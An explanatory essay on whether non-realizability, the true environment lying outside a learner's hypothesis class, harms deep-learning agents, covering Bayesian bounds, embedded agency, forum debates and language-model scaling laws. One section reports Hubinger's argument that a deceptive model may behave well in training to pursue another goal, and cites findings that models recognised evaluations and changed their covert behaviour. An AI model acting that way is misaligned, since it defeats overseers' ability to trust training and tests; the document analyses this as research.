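# Is non-realizability a practical problem for deep-learning agents?

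## What is realizability, and why do theories of ideal agents assume it?

In the mathematical theory of learning, realizability is the assumption that the process producing a learner's data matches one of the candidate descriptions the learner considers. Otherwise, the problem is non-realizable, and statisticians call the model misspecified. Most theorems showing that ideal agents predict accurately or make good decisions in the long run assume realizability. An agent that is a small part of its world cannot fully satisfy this assumption, and theorists have found cases where learning fails without it. Researchers disagree about whether those failures matter for neural-network agents, which nobody designed to satisfy the assumption and which often work well anyway.

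The candidates form the learner's hypothesis class. A Bayesian learner starts by giving each hypothesis a probability, and together these probabilities form its prior. As data arrive, the learner multiplies each hypothesis's probability by the probability that hypothesis gave the data, then rescales the products to sum to one, which gives the posterior. A prior has a grain of truth if it gives the true environment a probability above zero. A neural network has only an implicit hypothesis class, which consists of all the functions it could compute under some setting of its weights.

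According to Brittany Gelb's *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* (2025), the no-free-lunch theorems of learning theory imply that no agent can treat all conceivable environments as equally possible, or even consider them all.

Theorists often score predictions by log loss. A predictor that gave probability p to what then happened has a loss of ln(1/p), measured in nats. The loss is zero if p was 1, 0.69 nats if p was one half, and infinite if p was zero. Part of the loss is irreducible, since even someone who knows that a coin is fair has an average loss of 0.69 nats per flip. The average extra loss, beyond that of the true probabilities, is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence of the prediction from the truth. The member of the class with the lowest expected loss is best-in-class, and its divergence from the truth is the approximation error. Regret is a broader term for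 how much worse a learner does than some stated comparison, which may be the truth, the best-in-class predictor or, for an agent that acts, another policy (a rule for choosing actions).

### What a grain of truth buys

A Bayesian predicts with a mixture: the average of all its hypotheses' predictions, weighted by their current probabilities. Write μ for the true environment, w for its prior weight and ξ for the mixture. The probability that the mixture gives to any sequence x is a sum of non-negative terms, and one of those terms is w·μ(x). So

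$$\xi(x) \ge w\,\mu(x), \qquad \text{and hence} \qquad \ln\frac{1}{\xi(x)} \le \ln\frac{1}{\mu(x)} + \ln\frac{1}{w}.$$

The mixture's total log loss is at most ln(1/w) higher than that of a predictor who knows the truth, for every sequence of any length. *Optimality of Universal Bayesian Sequence Prediction for General Loss and Alphabet* (Marcus Hutter, 2003) uses this bound to prove that the mixture's predictions converge to the true probabilities, and that someone who bets on them does almost as well, on average, as someone who knows the truth.

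Suppose the true hypothesis starts with a prior weight of 1/1000. The learner's initial ignorance then adds at most ln(1000), or about 6.9 nats, to its total loss, however long it runs. That is roughly the surprise of ten fair coin flips, and it is negligible when averaged over a million observations. Even with a prior weight of one in a billion, the bound is only about 20.7 nats. This is why the theory requires little of the prior except that it include the truth.

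At w = 0 the bound is infinite, so the theorem no longer limits the loss, though it doesn't predict a large one either. Updating on evidence can't fix this, because Bayes' rule multiplies the prior weight, and a weight of zero stays zero. Joseph Doob's classical convergence theorem has the same gap. According to *Deceptive Credences* (2020), the theorem shows that a Bayesian's credences converge to the truth except on a set of sequences to which that Bayesian gives probability zero. That set can include worlds the learner ruled out at the start.

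Part of the guarantee still holds when the truth is not in the class. The inequality above applies to every hypothesis in the class, true or false, so the mixture never falls more than ln(1/w) behind any member with prior weight w. Hutter uses this to treat the case where the class lacks the truth but contains a close neighbour of it. If the neighbour's total KL divergence from the truth never exceeds a constant c, the learner's excess loss stays below ln(1/w) + c, where w is now the neighbour's weight. This condition is demanding because small errors add up. A hypothesis that is off by 0.01 nats on each observation accumulates 10,000 nats after a million of them, far more than the 6.9 nats for finding the hypothesis. When the truth is missing, the learner's excess loss therefore depends almost entirely on how good the best predictor in the class is.

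Theorists have mostly dealt with the danger by making the class enormous. Hutter writes that requiring a large enough class to contain the truth is "not a serious constraint". The extreme case is Ray Solomonoff's universal mixture, which includes every environment that a computer program could generate and gives each a weight that halves with every extra bit in its shortest program. Hutter argues that the real world should be in this class because physical theories are computable to any desired precision. AIXI, his model of an ideal agent, chooses its actions using a mixture of this kind, which makes it impossible to run on any computer.

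With smaller classes, the assumption is just a convenience. Hutter's *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation* (2007) assumes that the true environment is unknown "but known to be a member" of the class. The alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy, who helped develop infra-Bayesianism, a framework for the non-realizable case, said on the podcast AXRP in 2021 that virtually all theoretical work on reinforcement learning (learning to act from rewards) assumes that one hypothesis describes the world exactly. She added that without this assumption one can sometimes still prove things by assuming that the environment settles into a stable statistical pattern, but that the real world does not do that on any timescale of interest.

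The ln(1/w) bound applies to the exact mixture, which trained predictors only approximate. *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (Li and Teng, 2026) works out how much error the approximation can add. Suppose some opening pattern has probability 1/1000 under the mixture, and a trained predictor matches the mixture perfectly except that after this pattern it guesses blindly for 100 binary symbols. Averaged over the mixture, this flaw adds at most 0.1 bits of loss (a bit is the surprise of one fair coin flip), but in a world that always opens with the pattern, it can add up to 100 bits. In general, a predictor with an average shortfall of η can lose an extra amount of order η/w in an environment with prior weight w, even though its extra error averaged over the prior stays of order η. A grain of truth therefore protects a learned predictor much less than the ideal one, because as w shrinks, η/w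 grows much faster than ln(1/w).

### A coin outside the class

Gelb uses a coin to show how differently a learner can perform when its hypotheses don't include the truth. The learner assumes that the flips are independent and that the coin has a fixed probability of heads, with every value from 0 to 1 equally likely. Bayesian prediction then reduces to Laplace's rule of succession, which says that after h heads in n flips, the probability of heads on the next flip is (h + 1)/(n + 2). If the coin does have a fixed probability of heads, the rule's predictions converge to it.

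The ln(1/w) bound doesn't work as stated here, because a prior spread over a continuum of biases gives each one a weight of zero. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (Rathmanner and Hutter, 2011) gives a continuous version, which replaces w with the prior density at the true bias and adds a term that grows like the logarithm of n, the number of flips. On any sequence of flips, Laplace's rule has a total log loss at most ln(n + 1) nats higher than that of the best fixed bias chosen in hindsight. After 1,000 flips, that limit is again about 6.9 nats.

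Suppose instead that the flips strictly alternate between tails and heads. No fixed bias describes this pattern, so the prior is misspecified. The estimate settles at 1/2, which predicts the flips as well as any fixed bias can, and Gelb counts the result as a reasonable approximation.

In her other misspecified case, each run is twice as long as the one before: one head, two tails, four heads, eight tails and so on. After six runs the learner has seen 21 heads and 42 tails, and gives heads a probability of 22/65, about 0.34. The next 64 flips are all heads, which raises the estimate to 86/129, about 0.67, just before a run of 128 tails. The estimate keeps swinging between roughly a third and two thirds forever, with each swing taking twice as long as the last, and it is most misleading at the start of each new run.

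Laplace's rule predicts the doubling runs better than the alternating sequence, even though its estimate settles down only on the alternating one. Over the first 127 flips, its total log loss is about 83 nats on the doubling runs and about 90 on the alternating sequence, compared with 88 on either for a predictor that always assigns heads a probability of one half. Whether an estimate settles down therefore doesn't show whether it carries information about the next flip. A few lines of code would predict both sequences perfectly, with zero loss. Although Laplace's rule does slightly better than one half on average over the doubling runs, its estimate of "34 per cent heads" can't be read as a forecast of the next few flips.

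### Why an agent inside its world cannot hold the truth

Adding "alternating" and "doubling" to the list of hypotheses, each with a little weight, would fix the problem for either coin. In *Embedded Agency*, Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant (2019) argue that this kind of fix can't fully work for an agent living in the world it studies. They contrast Alexei, who plays a video game, with Emmy, who plays real life. Alexei is outside his game and can hold in his head every game it might turn out to be. Emmy has to model a world that contains her.

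An exact model of Emmy's world would have to include an exact model of Emmy, which would be as big as she is and leave no room for anything else. So she cannot store even one fully accurate hypothesis, and a method that starts with a large collection of hypotheses and eliminates the wrong ones will eventually eliminate them all. AIXI avoids this problem only because, like Alexei, it is bigger than any world it considers. AIXI is uncomputable but considers only computable environments. *The World Is Bigger!* (Lewandowski et al., 2025) has since formalized the size argument in a setting where the environment's own dynamics simulate the agent.

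Demski and Garrabrant acknowledge a limit to this argument in *Embedded World-Models* (2018), the longer treatment of the subject from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). A small agent might know the true laws of physics and the initial state of the universe, since both could be short to write down. It would then have the right model but be unable to work out most of what follows from it. This does not solve the problem for the Bayesian theory, because Bayes' rule requires the probability of the data under each hypothesis, and the agent cannot use a hypothesis if working out that probability takes too much computation.

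Kosoy makes the point in terms of computation instead of size. An agent has to run its hypotheses to use them, so each must take less computation than the agent does, and so must any average of them. As she said on AXRP, Bayesian agents therefore have "a dogmatic belief that the world has low computational complexity". This belief is false, but the agents give it probability one, so no evidence can change it.

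MIRI's text suggests a milder reading of the same prior, in which the hypotheses are experts and the posterior records how much the learner trusts each one. On this reading, AIXI need not believe that the world is computable. Whatever the world is like, the ln(1/w) inequality still guarantees that AIXI loses only a bounded amount to any computable predictor. Kosoy's charge of dogmatism applies to an agent that plans as if its mixture described the world, but has much less force against someone who only wants forecasts about as good as the best available forecaster's.

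A commenter under Gelb's article questioned whether a learner needs to simulate the truth. Suppose a hidden function takes a graph and returns either the size of the largest group of mutually connected points or the size of the largest group with no connections between them. Both are infeasible to compute on large graphs in general. Yet a learner who can choose the graphs can identify the function with a single query, a graph in which every point is connected to every other. Someone replied that the example works but is contrived, because nobody can write down a class that is feasible to learn and contains an exact description of the real universe unless they already know the universe. The reply seems right about exact descriptions, but it leaves open how much worse an agent does with only inexact ones.

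### Missing truth, lost accuracy, bad actions

Arguments about non-realizability often conflate three claims: that the true environment lies outside the learner's class of models, that this makes the learner's predictions worse, and that the learner acts badly as a result. The embeddedness argument all but settles the first claim for any agent that people could build. But that claim only describes a mathematical relation between a world and a set of models, which does no harm by itself. Lost accuracy and bad actions would make non-realizability a practical problem, and each needs its own evidence.

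A commenter on the forum copy of *Embedded World-Models* cited the Conant-Ashby theorem from cybernetics, which holds that every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system. The commenter concluded that an agent whose model does not match the world exactly will choose sub-optimal actions. That may be true, but every finite agent is sub-optimal, and the loss can be anything from negligible to catastrophic. Another commenter asked why an agent could not use a rough model of itself, as people seem to do when they rehearse a conversation. The reply was that the agent would have to reason approximately about the results of its own computations, which is a hard problem in theory, but this does not show that a rough model would work badly.

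A predictor's accuracy also doesn't determine how well an agent does by acting on its predictions. Suppose a gambler bets a dollar at even odds on whichever face Laplace's rule favours, and sits out when the rule is undecided. On the alternating sequence, where the estimate converges, the gambler loses every bet. On the doubling runs, the same gambler comes out ahead over time. In the run of 64 heads, for example, the gambler loses the first 21 bets, sits out one flip and wins the other 42. But if the gambler must commit to one face for a whole run before it begins, the rule picks the wrong face in every run after the first. The predictor, the sequence and the log loss are the same in both games, so the change in the decision problem alone turns the profit into a string of losses.

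When an agent only observes a sequence and bets on it, good predictions lead to good decisions, as Hutter proves for the realizable case. Realizability does not guarantee this when the agent's actions change what it sees. Such an agent's hypotheses must give the probabilities of observations and rewards for each course of action, as in *A Monte Carlo AIXI Approximation* (2009) by Veness and colleagues, but the agent collects data only on the course it takes. The convergence theorem that Gelb cites applies to the policy the agent follows, and she adds that the agent may continue to hold false beliefs about what would have happened if it had acted differently.

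The known guarantees that an agent will act well depend on realizability. Without it, according to MIRI's text, the posterior can oscillate forever, probabilities can be uncalibrated, estimates of averages and hidden quantities can be bad, and the learner can get causal structure wrong, even if its predictive loss is bounded. Causal errors matter for an agent that plans by predicting what its actions would cause. All existing proofs that AIXI acts well assume a realizable world, and according to the text, nobody knows whether it performs well when the truth is outside its hypothesis class.

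*Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) gives a rare example in which the three claims have to be judged separately. It studies a version of AIXI that uses Solomonoff's mixture to predict its own actions as well as its observations. The agent is harder to compute than anything in its class, so the true source of its history is outside the class by construction. Its predictions can then fail even in a very simple world, where each reward copies the previous action. For some sequences of actions, the mixture never becomes reliably confident that the copying will continue. But the proof lets an adversary choose those actions. The real agent would choose its own and might never produce such a sequence. A standard rescaling of the mixture's probabilities also restores learning in every deterministic environment of the kind the paper considers.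 Wyeth and Hutter leave open whether the original agent would behave badly.

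## Who thinks it matters for neural networks, and who does not?

No computer can run AIXI, so a failure proved for it need not occur in a neural network. Alignment researchers have argued about this mostly on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, two linked discussion sites, often in comments on each other's posts. Even those who expect problems disagree about what would cause them.

### Can an ideal that nobody can run guide a real agent?

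MIRI's *Embedded Agency* surveys the obstacles to a formal theory of good reasoning for agents that are part of their world. The blogger nostalgebraist replied in a comment that became the post *When does rationality-as-search have nontrivial implications?* The post argues that no theory of the usual kind could describe good reasoning for such agents.

The argument starts with a set S of strategies that a machine could carry out in practice. Theorists then define an ideal rule R that uses the evidence to follow either the best strategy in S or an average of the strategies weighted by performance. R can compete with every strategy in S because it has access to all of them, but R itself is usually not in S. In Solomonoff's theory, S contains the computable predictors and R is uncomputable. Logical induction, a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved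 them, competes with strategies that run in polynomial time but takes longer than polynomial time to run.

Any agent that people can build is a single program in S. Averaging several models and penalizing complicated ones may be good ideas, but a program that does both is still one member of S. R describes only the extra benefit of doing them on a scale that no program can manage. For this reason, nostalgebraist denies that good agents approximate R. A strong chess player's moves will resemble those of someone who consults all possible chess players and weights their advice by past results, but the player is not following that rule, "not even approximately". If this is right, a proof that R goes wrong when the truth is missing from its list has little bearing on a trained network, which has one setting of its weights and does not use a list.

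The best-known kind of counterexample also comes from chess. Minimax search, the ideal method, follows every line of play to the end of the game and assumes the best reply at each step. That takes too much computation, but it led to a practical method that searches only a few moves ahead and scores the resulting positions with a rough rule. As a commenter pointed out, this works fairly well.

In reply, nostalgebraist compared this to computing π. Many infinite series add up to π, but an estimate isn't good just because it is a shortened version of one of them. After ten terms, the series 4(1 − 1/3 + 1/5 − …) is still off by about 0.1, while another classical series, √12(1 − 1/(3·3) + 1/(5·3²) − …), is off by about two millionths. Shortened minimax happens to work, but Solomonoff's mixture does not shorten so well. A cap on the length of its programs that is low enough to make the computation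 feasible is too low for the mixture to be useful.

More recent chess programs provide some evidence for both sides. Large transformers trained to predict the position scores of Stockfish, a chess engine that searches, can play at grandmaster level against humans without searching, even though almost every game reaches positions absent from the training data. Such a network is a single strategy that doesn't draw on others, as nostalgebraist would expect. But it was trained on a search program's scores, and it still plays somewhat worse than that program.

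Another commenter defended ideal theory as a way to keep track of approximations. For example, working out how a depth camera is moving is very hard in general, but it takes little computation if one assumes that successive images differ mainly by simple geometric transformations. When the system misbehaves, that assumption is the first thing to check. On this view, the theory is modestly useful because it identifies realizability as one of the assumptions to check when an agent misbehaves.

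In the comments under *When does rationality-as-search have nontrivial implications?*, its author also illustrates the complaint with a joke theory of rationality that tells people to do the most rational thing and to stay hydrated. Rational people will mostly conform to this theory, but the hydration advice doesn't explain their success. Similarly, many machine-learning techniques can be described after the fact as Bayesian averaging, but "we didn't get neural networks from Bayesian first principles." *Against strong bayesianism* uses Blockhead, an imaginary machine that gives the right answer to every input without anything like reasoning, to make the related point that an idealized version of a process may be a different type of thing from the process. One reply was that economists model people as Bayesian decision-makers without believing that this describes how people's brains work,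 and that the same fiction may be useful for AI.

Despite nostalgebraist's argument, the ideal theory still has one consequence for real agents, at least in prediction. Where the mixture R predicts very badly, every reasonably short program in S does too. By the ln(1/w) bound, if R loses 1,000 nats on a sequence, a program with prior weight 2⁻¹⁰⁰ must lose at least 930 on it, because ln(2¹⁰⁰) is about 69. But if R's posterior swings back and forth, it doesn't follow that the programs' posteriors do too, since a program in S may have no posterior at all.

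According to adamShimi (2021), in *Infra-Bayesianism Unwrapped*, almost all alignment researchers agree that experiments alone cannot show an advanced AI to be safe, but they disagree about whether mathematics can supply the missing guarantee. He cites Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, as someone pessimistic that such mathematical results exist. Someone could share that pessimism and still expect agents to fail because the truth is not among their hypotheses. But anyone who wants to prove theorems about real-world agents must deal with non-realizability, even if networks cope with it well in practice.

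### Must a learner simulate what it learns?

The graph example in the comments on *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* challenges the theory in a different way. In it, a learner needs only one query to identify which of two infeasible functions it faces. The commenter concluded that the difficulty of learning must depend on the complexity of the whole hypothesis class, not on how hard its individual members are to run.

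The reply granted this but called it mostly immaterial, because nobody can specify a learnable class that contains the exact universe. The graph example is easy because its designer narrowed the possibilities to two. People build learning algorithms because they don't know most of what the agent will need, and writing down even what they do know takes too much work, so they need a very broad class that assumes little.

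In the graph example, the learner knows after the query which function it faces, but it still can't work out the answer for a large, unfamiliar graph. An agent that needs those answers must estimate them, and its performance depends on how good the estimates are. The example therefore doesn't show that an agent can do without simulation.

In a related exchange, a critic disputed the claim that an agent must be smaller than a world that contains it. The critic cited quines, programs that print their own source code, as evidence that a thing can contain a full description of itself. The critic added that two programs of very different length can behave identically, so a part can have a longer description than the whole. These are fair objections to the slogan that a part can't contain the whole, but they are weaker against Kosoy's argument from computation.

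As adamShimi notes, quoting the introduction to infra-Bayesianism, classical results for learning to predict from a fixed dataset or a stream of examples extend to the non-realizable case, but reinforcement learning has few comparable results. The commenter's optimism therefore has better theoretical support for a network that classifies images than for one that chooses actions.

### Is the missing truth to blame, or the training?

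Kosoy and Evan Hubinger, another alignment researcher, argued about a proposed solution to the inner alignment problem, the risk that a system trained towards one goal will pursue another. The proposed Bayesian algorithm tracks the posterior probabilities of many models and acts only when the plausible ones agree, so that the true model supports every action.

Kosoy thought deep learning could achieve something similar. She suggested training a network on synthetic environments drawn from a prior, with a reward of zero whenever it declines to predict and asks the user instead. Its developers could compare its performance with the theoretical optimum and use adversarial training to search for environments where it fails. If it made almost no mistakes across the vast majority of these environments, it would be very unlikely to make mistakes in use, assuming realizability.

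Hubinger objected that the trained network may not be trying to earn that reward. He compared two agents that plan in the same way but have different goals. The aligned agent has to encode the whole intended objective, which may be complicated. The deceptive one can have almost any simple goal, because it behaves well in training as a means to that goal. Both fit the training data, but the deceptive agent is simpler, so a learner that favours simplicity will prefer it.

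Kosoy answered that this explains how an agent could turn bad under distribution shift, but that her proposal involves no distribution shift. She argued that if the real environment is in effect another draw from the training prior, the network can't tell that training has ended. Hubinger thought it was probably impossible to keep any competitive model from telling training from deployment. Kosoy replied that he was then denying realizability, and should attribute the problem to that assumption instead of the gap between Bayesian methods and deep learning.

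At first Hubinger didn't see what realizability had to do with deceptive models. He took it to mean only that the true model has non-zero prior probability, which doesn't help if a deceptive model has a higher prior and the training data can't distinguish the two. Kosoy meant a more demanding guarantee, whose strength depends on how much prior probability the true environment has. Hubinger agreed that the difficulty lay in realizability under her definition, but he seriously questioned whether the assumption could ever apply in practice.

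The definition matters because a prior can have a grain of truth, meaning that it gives the real environment some positive weight, without ruling out that the network fails there. Suppose the environments in which a network fails have a combined prior probability of one in a million. A real environment with a prior weight of 1/1000 can't be among them, but one with a weight of one in a billion can.

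Hubinger's point about training still holds despite this agreement. Suppose that a deceptive model starts with twice the prior weight of an aligned one and that both fit the data equally well. Bayes' rule then keeps the odds at two to one, however much data arrives. An algorithm that keeps both models can stop and ask for help when their predictions differ, while one that keeps only the more probable model cannot detect the difference. Hubinger thought SGD was more like the second algorithm, and experiments on trained networks can test this. If he is right, the difference between Bayesian inference and deep learning matters even when the hypothesis class contains the truth.

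There is now some indirect evidence that models can tell training from use. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, reported that models often wrote in their reasoning that they were being evaluated, and that this awareness made them take fewer covert actions. Although recognizing a test is not quite the same as recognizing training, the finding makes Hubinger's doubt more credible and weakens any guarantee that depends on training and use looking alike to the model.

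### Assumptions that hold because someone enforces them

David Krueger, a machine-learning researcher, counts realizability among a larger group of convenient but false assumptions. In his short post *False assumptions and leaky abstractions in machine learning and AI safety*, he observes that statements of machine-learning problems often assume things that everyone knows to be false. A standard example is that data are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.), meaning that each example comes separately from the same unchanging source. Researchers make this true enough by fixing a dataset and splitting it at random into training and test sets. Krueger also thinks the notion of agency in reinforcement learning is a leaky abstraction, a simplified picture that stops working when the details it leaves out start to matter.

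Deep-learning researchers can ignore realizability largely because they split their data randomly into training and test sets. If a network classifies 10,000 randomly chosen test examples, its measured accuracy will usually be within about one percentage point of its true accuracy on that source of data, whether or not the network could represent the process behind the data. This guarantee applies only while the source stays the same.

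A commenter suggested that the problems of embedded agency come from overly strong assumptions about the world, and Krueger said this was basically his view. The commenter's example was AIXI's "anvil problem", in which an agent that thinks of itself as outside the world has no reason to protect its computer from a falling anvil. Krueger added two more abstractions that could fail. Theorists often treat an agent's actions as if nothing in the world had caused them, and some safety proposals assume a box from which no information escapes.

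The best answer to Krueger may be one that a defender of AIXI made in a different argument. No lossless compression program can shrink every possible file, but compression works in practice because real files have structure. Similarly, a false assumption may do no harm if the world is regular enough. Krueger accepts that the assumptions hold well enough in most machine-learning research. The disagreement is about what happens outside such research. An agent's actions change the data it will see next, and nobody can shuffle that data in advance. But such an agent can fail even if its hypothesis class contains the truth, because the training data may not single out the function that would work.

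### What evidence would favour each side

If practical methods kept arriving before their Bayesian explanations, that would support nostalgebraist's view. It would count against the view if someone used the ideal theory to predict a previously unseen failure in networks, such as an estimate that keeps swinging however much data arrives, and then found it.

To test whether inexact models are enough, researchers could train networks of increasing size on a process that none of them can compute exactly. If the excess loss keeps shrinking and decisions improve along with it, non-realizability matters little in that setting. It matters more if the loss levels off well above the irreducible part, or if decisions stay bad while predictions improve. If the loss does level off, researchers would still need to rule out poor training, which can also keep a network from reaching the lowest loss its class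 allows.

Kosoy and Hubinger both expect good behaviour in synthetic environments, so observing it can't show which of them is right. A better test would be to make the training environments steadily broader and more realistic. If agents misbehave less in deployment as training covers more real conditions, that supports Kosoy's diagnosis. If capable models keep finding cues that training is over and behave differently in response, that supports Hubinger's doubt that anyone can satisfy Kosoy's assumption.

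Krueger proposed testing his own view by building settings where the usual assumptions can break. Researchers could let one model's outputs influence its later data while an identical model learns from a fixed dataset. A slight, gradual loss of performance in the first model would suggest that the false assumptions are mostly harmless, while a sudden collapse would suggest that enforcing them had hidden a real problem.

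## Are large networks big enough to contain the truth?

One response to non-realizability is to build a bigger network. Mathematicians have proved that large enough networks can approximate almost any function, and many networks have enough adjustable weights, or parameters, to memorize all their training data, but neither fact implies that a network's implicit class contains the process that generated the data. For language models, researchers have measured how the loss falls as networks grow, which gives a rough idea of how far a large network remains from the truth.

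### What universal approximation guarantees

A class of functions is a universal approximator if it can match any continuous function on a closed, bounded region to any desired accuracy. Zhao explains in *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) that networks with a single hidden layer have this property for almost any continuous activation function that is not a polynomial.

The idea behind the proof is easiest to see with one input. We can divide the input's range into short intervals and give the network one unit per boundary, which switches on when the input passes that boundary. If each unit's weight equals the change in the target function since the previous boundary, the output follows the target in steps. If the target's slope never exceeds 10, steps 0.001 wide keep the error within 0.01, and about 1,000 units cover inputs from 0 to 1.

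With ten inputs, a grid that fine has 10³⁰ cells. Some functions can be approximated with much smaller networks. Barron's theorem applies to functions whose frequency content meets a certain restriction. For these, the average squared error falls in proportion to 1/k, where k is the number of hidden units. But a real environment may not meet the restriction.

The universal approximation theorem lets the network grow as the required error shrinks, but an agent has one network of a fixed size. A network can also approximate a function closely without containing it, as a sine wave shows. Many networks use units that leave positive numbers unchanged and turn negative ones into zero. With a single input, the output of such a network is a line with finitely many bends. It can follow a sine wave closely over any bounded stretch, but it continues straight after its last bend, so no network of this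 kind contains the sine wave, however large it is. Finally, the theorem proves only that good weights exist, not that training can find them.

Zhao considers realizability a clean starting point for theory, but he writes that more commonly no member of the class is exactly right and some are close enough for the task. Such a problem is approximately realizable, meaning that the best predictor in the class comes within some tolerance of the truth. The term is informative only if the tolerance and the distribution of inputs are specified. A network might match the sine wave almost perfectly for inputs between 0 and 100 and be useless at 1,000.

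### Fitting the data without finding the process

Overparameterized networks have more parameters than training examples. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016), Zhang, Bengio and colleagues tested how much such networks can memorize. They took CIFAR10, a standard set of small photographs in ten categories, and replaced every training label with a random one. With the same training settings, several networks still learned all or nearly all of the labels. Their accuracy on new images was about 10 per cent, the same as guessing. On ImageNet, which has 1,000 categories, a network learned 95.2 per cent of about a million random labels.

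The same CIFAR10 networks also fitted the true labels almost perfectly, but their accuracy on new images then ranged from about 50 to 89 per cent, depending on the design. A near-perfect training score was therefore not a reliable guide to accuracy on new images.

Zhang and colleagues also proved that a network with one hidden layer and 2n + d parameters can fit any labels to any n distinct inputs, where d is the number of values in each input. The first d parameters project the inputs onto a line where no two coincide. Another n place a bend in the output before each point, and the last n set the slopes so that the output matches every label. For the 50,000 training images of CIFAR10, with 3,072 values each, this takes 103,072 parameters, while the best network in the experiment had about 1.6 million.

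A network can therefore fit data from a process it can't compute. For example, it could memorize the size of the largest group of mutually connected points in each of 50,000 graphs and still be useless on a new graph.

The reverse can also happen, as in the random-label experiment. Each label was drawn uniformly at random from ten categories, so the true predictor gives every category a probability of one tenth. All of these networks can compute that predictor with their output weights set to zero, so the learning problem was realizable. Training led the networks away from this solution because memorizing the labels lowered the training loss further. On new images with random labels, equal probabilities give the lowest possible expected loss, ln(10) or about 2.30 nats, and any other prediction raises it.

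*Memorization in image classification* (2026) adds that networks that have perfectly memorized the same random labels still differ substantially on unseen inputs. A network's performance on new data therefore depends on which of the many possible fits training produces.

As a model grows, its error on new data often falls, rises to a peak around the size at which it can just fit every training example, and then falls again. Researchers call this double descent. The second fall is unexpected under classical statistics, which suggests that a model with enough parameters to fit noise will predict badly.

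Linear regression provides a simple case. Suppose there are n training examples and p parameters, the inputs are independent and normally distributed, and the labels contain noise with variance σ². When several sets of weights fit the data exactly, the method picks the set with the smallest total square. Fitting the noise then adds the following amount to the expected squared error on new data:

$$\sigma^2\,\frac{p}{n-p-1}\ \text{ if } p<n-1, \qquad \sigma^2\,\frac{n}{p-n-1}\ \text{ if } p>n+1.$$

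With 100 examples, this is about σ² for 50 parameters, 10σ² for 90, 11σ² for 110 and only 0.11σ² for 1,000. Near 100 parameters, there is almost no choice of weights, and they have to be extreme to fit every noisy point. With 1,000, many sets of weights fit, and the set with the smallest weights spreads the noise thinly. But choosing small weights also shrinks the real signal, so the total error doesn't always fall. Double descent shows that extra capacity doesn't have to be harmful, but it can occur whether or not the truth is in the class.

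### How close language models come

A language model predicts the next token, which is a word or part of a word, from the tokens before it. Hoffmann and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 such models at DeepMind, with up to about 16 billion parameters, and summarized their losses with a formula called a scaling law:

$$L(N,D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{a}} + \frac{B}{D^{b}}$$

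Here L is the log loss in nats per token, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. Each term has an intended meaning:

- E is the irreducible loss, which Hoffmann and colleagues call the "entropy of natural text".
- A/Nᵃ is the approximation error for networks with N parameters.
- B/Dᵇ is the further loss from training on a limited amount of text and going through it only once.

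The published constants are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, a = 0.34 and b = 0.28. For Chinchilla, the model that the team then built with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens, the formula gives

$$L \approx 1.69 + \frac{406.4}{(7\times10^{10})^{0.34}} + \frac{410.7}{(1.4\times10^{12})^{0.28}} \approx 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163 \approx 1.94.$$

If the terms in the Chinchilla scaling law mean what they are supposed to, the best network of Chinchilla's size has a loss about 0.08 nats per token higher than that of the true distribution. On a typical token, it gives the actual next token about 92 per cent of the probability that the true distribution does.

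But small losses add up, and after 1,000 tokens the difference is about 80 nats. A typical document of that length from the true source is about e⁸⁰, or 10³⁵, times more probable under the true distribution than under the network. For the network that training actually produced, whose loss also includes the data term, the difference is about 250 nats. Someone who knew both sets of probabilities could easily distinguish the network from the truth over a page or two, even if the two were close on each token. Nobody knows the true probabilities, though, and a human reader might notice nothing wrong. Text prediction is approximately realizable at a tolerance of 0.1 nats per token, but not at one nat per document.

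Making a network larger reduces the difference only slowly. Halving the size term takes a network about eight times as large. Cutting it to one nat per 1,000 tokens would take about 450,000 times as many parameters as Chinchilla has, or some 30 quadrillion, if the formula held that far. Under the formula, no finite network reaches the truth, but this follows from the shape of the curve the researchers chose, so it isn't independent evidence.

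The size term also depends on how well the networks were trained, since nobody has found the best possible network of any given size. If larger networks were merely easier to train, that would appear in the fit as a smaller approximation error.

### Why the floor is uncertain

The constants of 2022 are now mainly of historical interest. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the original data points from the colours in a published figure and fitted the formula again. They found that the original fitting program had stopped too early. The paper had also rounded b from 0.2849 to 0.28, which overstated the data term by about 13 per cent for a typical dataset. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) had already fitted the same formula to models trained on C4, a different collection of text. The three fits give these values, in nats per token,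 for a model with Chinchilla's parameters and training tokens:

| Fit | Irreducible loss E | Size term | Data term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues | 1.69 | 0.08 | 0.16 |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | 1.82 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* | 1.87 | 0.08 | 0.08 |

The size term barely changes. But E rises by about 0.13, more than the whole size term, between the first two fits, which use data from the same experiments. The third value of E may differ partly because that fit uses different text.

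Even if E is wrong, the formula can still serve its main purpose, which is to choose the best model size for a given amount of computation. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) derives the optimum by finding where the slope of the loss is zero, and E drops out of the slope because it is a constant. Engineers can therefore choose sizes well with the wrong value of E, so their success doesn't show that E measures the randomness of text.

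Even a perfect fit could not separate true randomness in text from an error that networks of every size share. If the true entropy of text were 1.50 nats per token and a shared error added 0.19 to every network's loss, the measured losses would be the same as if the entropy were 1.69 and there were no shared error. The fitted E would be 1.69 in both cases.

Limited context is one possible source of error shared by all the networks. Hoffmann and colleagues define the best predictor as one that sees only as much preceding text as the models do. If the last chapter of a novel depends on a clue further back than the models can see, every network predicts that chapter less well, and the extra loss is included in E. *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* (2026) starts from the hypothesis that uncertainty about the next token falls as a power of the length of the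 preceding text. If so, a longer window would lower E. A weakness in the training method could also be part of E if it affected large and small networks equally.

*Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) equates the floor with the loss of the best possible predictor. That is correct if the floor is the true entropy, but it can't show that a fitted constant equals that entropy. In particle physics, *Neural Scaling Laws for Jet Generation* (2026) uses a fitted floor to estimate the entropy of its data.

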